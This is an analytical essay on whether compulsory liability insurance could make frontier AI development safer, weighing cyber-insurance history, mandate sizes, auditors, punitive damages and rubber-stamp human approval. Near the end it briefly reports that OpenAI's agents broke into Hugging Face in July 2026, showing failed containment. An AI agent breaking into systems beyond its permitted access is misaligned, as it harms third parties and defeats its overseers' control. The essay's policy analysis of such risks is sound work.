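Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that insurers could make most AI systems much safer. They make an exception for self-driving cars, because crashes are hard to hide and may be frequent enough to study. They expect insurance for chatbots and agents to turn out like cyber insurance, which they think has done little to reduce customers' risk in more than two decades.

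Cyber insurers started with very little data. Companies had to report breaches of personal data but not most other attacks, and many kept those quiet to protect their reputations and avoid lawsuits. Attackers also changed their methods. In 2019 and 2020, a wave of ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, surprised insurers, and they doubled or tripled many customers' premiums.

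Insurers also struggled to tell careful customers from careless ones. They relied on long questionnaires that didn't measure how well a company had set up its safeguards, and brokers and clients resisted more intrusive checks. Most premiums therefore depended on a company's revenue or industry. A company that improved its security often paid no less.

The insurers' help sometimes reduced lawsuits without reducing attacks. The lawyers they supplied after a breach didn't always want a record of which safeguards had been in place, because victims might use it in court. Without those records, the insurers couldn't learn which safeguards worked.

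Cyber insurance has improved since then. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits nervous insurers in the 2010s with helping to make multi-factor login standard. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, reports that insurers now scan customers' systems continuously instead of relying only on yearly questionnaires. CSIS, however, says the market took about 20 years to mature and never developed the means to check customers properly. The spread of multi-factor login suggests insurers can change behaviour, but nobody in this debate gives a figure for how many attacks they prevented.

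Trout's 2025 paper also cites cyber insurers' finances. In 2017, the year of NotPetya and another large attack, claims were only 32.4% of premiums. So insurers charged enough overall, partly because they excluded or limited many catastrophic losses. This isn't evidence that their customers became safer, and Trout says it reveals little about how well insurers priced each customer's risk.

Trout and colleagues concede in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* that insurers who can't model a technology's risks can't effectively reward good behaviour. But Trout argues that even crude premiums would discourage companies from deploying too much AI too fast. Suppose an insurer charges a developer 1% of its $10 billion revenue, or $100 million. Spending $30 million on safeguards would not reduce that premium. Postponing a product that would bring in $2 billion would save $20 million in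 premiums, which is a very weak reason to give up the sales. A premium like this also discourages a harmless translation tool as much as a dangerous agent with the same revenue.

### Which failings could insurers correct?

Trout expected to find that the main problem at the leading AI companies was that they are judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the damages they could owe, and was surprised to conclude otherwise. He guesses that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI would not act much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash in case of a major accident. Trout finished this research before joining AIUC.

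He thinks the race for market share matters more. A developer that reduces its model's false statements has a better product to sell, so competition encourages that work, but preventing a rare catastrophe attracts few customers. In a survey that Trout cites, 70% of machine-learning experts wanted safety research to get more priority. For a start-up that is losing money, falling behind its rivals is a more immediate threat than a lawsuit over a disaster that may never happen.

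Another problem is that when one company pays for safety research, the others can copy the results. After the accident at Three Mile Island, the public turned against nuclear power as a whole, and a disaster at one AI company could similarly turn people against all of them. Each company would therefore like its rivals to be careful, whether or not it is careful itself. Start-up founders also tend to be overconfident, and the one who most underestimates a danger is likely to be the first to take the risk.

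Trout admits that a fair premium alone would not slow the race, because each company would face the same trade-offs as before. The insurer would have to act more directly, for instance by refusing cover without certain safeguards or by paying for research that all its customers can use. The insurer has little reason to trade safety for speed, because it doesn't care which of its customers wins. But Trout expects insurers to enforce only a minimum standard. He doubts they would fund new ways of building AI that have no bearing on the products they already insure.

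### How much cover would insurers sell?

Trout proposes a *deep* mandate for a few leading developers, with coverage limits of $2 billion or more and no exclusions for disasters such as the failure of critical infrastructure. He expects little from a broad mandate with limits of around $100 million, because customers already push companies to fix ordinary product faults, and insurers with so little at stake would wait for claims before studying the risk. An insurer that could lose $2 billion on one policy would have to study the risk first.

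Insurers may also be unwilling to sell the policy. After talking to insurers, Trout expects that a few might offer several hundred million dollars of cover for an annual premium of 6% to 10% of the limit, but that cover much above $500 million would probably be unavailable. AI Central's *The coverage gap* reports that Aon's Kevin Kalinich told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from a single company. These are insiders' impressions, but they suggest that the $2 billion policy is far larger than insurers would sell today.

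The premium on a $500 million policy would do little to improve safety. The AI company in the first section had $1 billion in assets and could halve a 1% chance of a $10 billion loss by spending $30 million a year. With $500 million of cover, this precaution would lower its fair premium by $2.5 million a year. It would also reduce the expected loss of the company's own assets by $5 million a year, as it would without insurance. Together, these savings would cover only a quarter of the precaution's cost.

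An insurer could instead refuse to cover the company unless it took the precaution. But a competitor would drop that condition for about $2.5 million more in premium, and the company would accept. If there were only one insurer, it could insist on the precaution, because the company couldn't buy cover elsewhere.

This is one reason Trout wants the developers to form a mutual. If they don't, he would have the government threaten to create a *joint underwriting association*, a pool through which insurers sell cover that the ordinary market doesn't offer. He expects it to charge more than a mutual and invest less in prevention. Under either arrangement, a mandate of realistic size would improve safety mainly through the insurer's conditions, and much less through the premium.

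### Did insurance make other industries safer?

Supporters of insurance often cite large safety improvements. The table's figures for cars, workplaces and nuclear power come from Trout's 2026 article.

| Industry | What happened | Why this doesn't isolate the effect of insurance |
|---|---|---|
| Cars | Deaths per mile fell by 90% over the 20th century | Roads, vehicles, traffic laws and medical care also improved |
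| Workplaces | Injury rates fell by 50% between 1926 and 1945 | Technology improved, and employers had become liable for injuries in the 1910s |
| Nuclear power | Critical safety incidents fell more than tenfold | Federal regulators and the industry's own institute also inspected reactors |
| Cyber | Claims were 32.4% of premiums in 2017 | This measures insurers' finances and not the number of attacks |

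Insurers plausibly contributed to the first three improvements. They paid for crash tests and sent safety engineers into factories and nuclear plants. But none of these figures comes from comparing insured companies or drivers with similar uninsured ones, so they can't show how much of the improvement came from insurance.

Studies with better comparisons give mixed results. In one American study, safer drivers were more likely to let their insurer monitor them in return for a possible discount, and those who did became 30% safer still. This is good evidence for monitoring, but these drivers volunteered, and a mandate would also apply to companies that don't want to be monitored. Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia, however, found strong evidence that car insurance makes drivers less careful.

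The nuclear industry offers better evidence on whether insurers can judge a rare risk. In 1981, researchers worked out from premiums that insurers expected serious damage to a reactor core about once in 400 years of operation. The latest government-commissioned report had put it at once in 20,000 years. A 1992 review of actual accidents found the insurers' figure more accurate. The insurers may have been closer partly because premiums include a margin for uncertainty, which makes any risk look higher. Their ratings of individual plants also broadly matched the federal regulator's, so they could apparently tell safer plants from less safe ones. However, the accident at Three Mile Island happened even though its owners already had liability insurance.

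Pollution is closer to the AI case, because a company that causes a large spill may be unable to pay for it. Trout cites Judson Boomhower's study of drilling companies as evidence that compulsory insurance can improve outcomes. Other research on oil spills and leaking storage tanks also suggests that insurance reduces harm from severe accidents. For frequent, minor pollution, one study found that insured companies became less careful, and another found a weak improvement at best. This pattern supports Trout's preference for catastrophe cover. But frontier models change much faster than storage tanks, and inspectors can't recognize a dangerous model the way they can recognize a leaking tank.

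### Insurers or hired auditors?

Several American proposals would have government-licensed private auditors check AI developers. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire such auditors, and Connecticut has created a pilot scheme with up to five of them. Weil (2026) objects in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* that developers would typically choose and pay their own auditors. Before the 2008 financial crisis, companies selling securities shopped around for the credit-rating agency that would give them the best rating, and he expects AI developers to do the same with auditors.

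Weil would have insurers assess AI developers. They could employ the same specialists as auditors, but would lose money if they approved a dangerous developer. The government would have to set the minimum cover and check that insurers could pay claims, but it would not have to judge AI models. Each policy would cover all of a developer's operations for a year. A major change, such as training a new frontier model or publishing its weights, would require a new assessment.

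Weil's precedent is Underwriters Laboratories, which tests products for safety. Fire insurers backed its founding in 1894 because they had to pay when faulty wiring burned down a building. Manufacturers now pay for the tests, which looks like a conflict of interest. He thinks the system still works because the people who buy a product are usually the ones it would hurt, so they want honest tests. But an AI system that attacks a company's computers can harm people who never chose to use it.

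Weil is right about the auditors' conflict of interest, but developers would choose their insurers too. He replies that an insurer that charges too little pays for the mistake in claims. That works when claims arrive every month. But an insurer that puts a developer's yearly chance of a $500 million claim at 0.2%, when it is really 1%, still has a 90% chance of going ten years without a claim. By then, the person who set the price may have moved to another job. Trout also notes that underwriters can benefit from selling policies now and leaving the losses to their successors.

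For the most extreme disasters, Weil accepts that premiums would not reflect the risk, because the insurer itself could not pay. He would require insurers to disclose their risk assessments, hold them liable for false ones, and keep public oversight of these risks. Disclosure would also help a regulator spot underpriced policies by comparing assessments before anyone suffered a loss. But the regulator would then need some of the expertise that insurers were supposed to provide.

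As with the safety-linked bonds, Weil expects precautions against insurable losses to prevent some worse ones too. He points to July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He says the break-in revealed weakened safeguards and failed containment, which could also lead to a far larger disaster.

### Punishing near misses

Ordinary damages do not deter the largest harms. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* gives the example of an AI system that kills one million people. Its developer could not pay the damages even with insurance, so it would have no financial reason to care whether the death toll might be two million instead. Weil therefore wants punitive damages, which go beyond compensation, to be large enough after near misses to make the developer pay for the risk it took.

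Suppose an AI developer's practice has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm that nobody could pay for. The expected harm is $100 million a year. If the practice also has a 1 in 50 chance each year of a near miss that ends in court, the punitive damages should be $100 million divided by 1/50, or $5 billion. The developer would then pay an average of $100 million a year, and would take any precaution that cost less than the expected harm it prevented.

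If near misses happen only once in 1,000 years, the same calculation gives $100 billion. Few developers could pay that, so the judgment-proof problem would return. The proposal therefore works best when near misses are much more common than disasters and the developer is rich. A court would also have to estimate the chance of something that didn't happen. If one expert says 1 in 10,000 and another says 1 in a million, the award would be $5 billion under the first estimate and $50 million under the second.

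Such large awards would also give companies a strong reason to hide near misses. The awards would have to come with compulsory incident reports and protection for employees who speak up.

### What a mandate could cost

Moral hazard grows with the amount of cover and is a particular concern for the richest companies. Alphabet could probably pay a $2 billion judgment itself, so it already has a financial incentive to avoid one. If an insurer would pay instead, that incentive disappears unless the premium or the insurer's conditions replace it. Weil would have insured companies bear part of each loss, which helps, but a $100 million deductible would be a small loss for Alphabet.

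A single insurer for the whole industry would prevent competition between lenient insurers, but it might discourage better safeguards. When liability depends on negligence, courts often compare a company with the rest of its industry. If one developer adopted a better safeguard, the others might look negligent for not having it, and the same insurer might have to pay the claims against them. Trout recommends strict liability partly for this reason, because the insurer would then pay for the harm whatever the industry's usual practice was.

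A single insurer could also stop a project by refusing to cover it. Weil says that if a company has to slow down because it can't afford the premium, "that is the system working". This is true if the premium reflects the harm the company is likely to do. But an insurer pays when a model causes a disaster and earns nothing extra when the model helps cure a disease, so the insurer may demand too much caution. A $2 billion mandate would halt both safe and dangerous developers if nobody sold the cover. A legislature would have to make sure a mutual or pool existed first, and should let developers appeal against a refusal.

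The cost would fall most heavily on small companies. At the rates Trout reports, $500 million of cover would cost $30 million to $50 million a year. That is less than 0.2% of Anthropic's annual revenue, if the second half of 2026 matches the first, but 30% to 50% for a start-up with revenue of $100 million. If the largest companies could insure themselves through their own subsidiaries, their smaller rivals would also have to find cover in a thinner market. Trout suggests that the required cover could rise with a developer's activity. This would help small companies, but a developer with a dangerous model and few customers would need little cover.

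A mandate might also lead governments to neglect their own work. Schwarcz and Wolff think this happened in cybersecurity, where regulators expected the private sector, led by insurers, to collect data on attacks. They argue that compulsory reporting could have started twenty years earlier. Trout sees the same danger but notes that private rules can work well alongside public ones. In nuclear power, the industry's inspectors have more influence because the federal regulator can take away a licence.

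### Would insurers reward real oversight?

If required cover falls when a person approves an AI agent's actions, companies have a reason to hire people who approve everything. Insurers have only a limited reason to prevent this, because they pay for the errors an inattentive approver misses only when their customer is liable. Schwarcz and Wolff warn that insurers may encourage "symbolic safeguards" that help in court without making the system safer.

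Suppose an agent's errors cost a company's clients $1 million a year. When no human approves the agent's actions, courts find the company negligent in 60% of cases. The company then hires a clerk who approves each action and stops 14% of the errors, about the same share as testers stopped in Anthropic's experiment. If the clerk's approval convinces courts that the company was careful, they might find negligence in only 20% of the remaining cases.

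| | No human approval | Clerk who stops 14% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Clients' losses | $1 million | $860,000 |
| Insurer pays, if liability depends on negligence | $600,000 | $172,000 |
| Clients bear, if liability depends on negligence | $400,000 | $688,000 |
| Insurer pays under strict liability | $1 million | $860,000 |

When liability depends on negligence, the clerk saves the insurer $428,000 but prevents only $140,000 of harm. The insurer could offer a large discount for the clerk's signature even though the clients would be worse off. A law that also reduced the required cover when a clerk signs would add a second reward on top of that discount.

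Under strict liability, the insurer saves exactly the $140,000 of harm that the clerk prevents. It would offer a much larger discount for a check that stopped 89% of errors, as Anthropic's automatic one did with dangerous commands, even though no person approved anything. It would also have good reason to find out which clerks were paying attention. For small errors that lead to claims every month, it could compare its customers' claims. For a failure that happens once in a century, it would have no claims to compare, so the discount would have to depend on how many planted errors the clerk caught.
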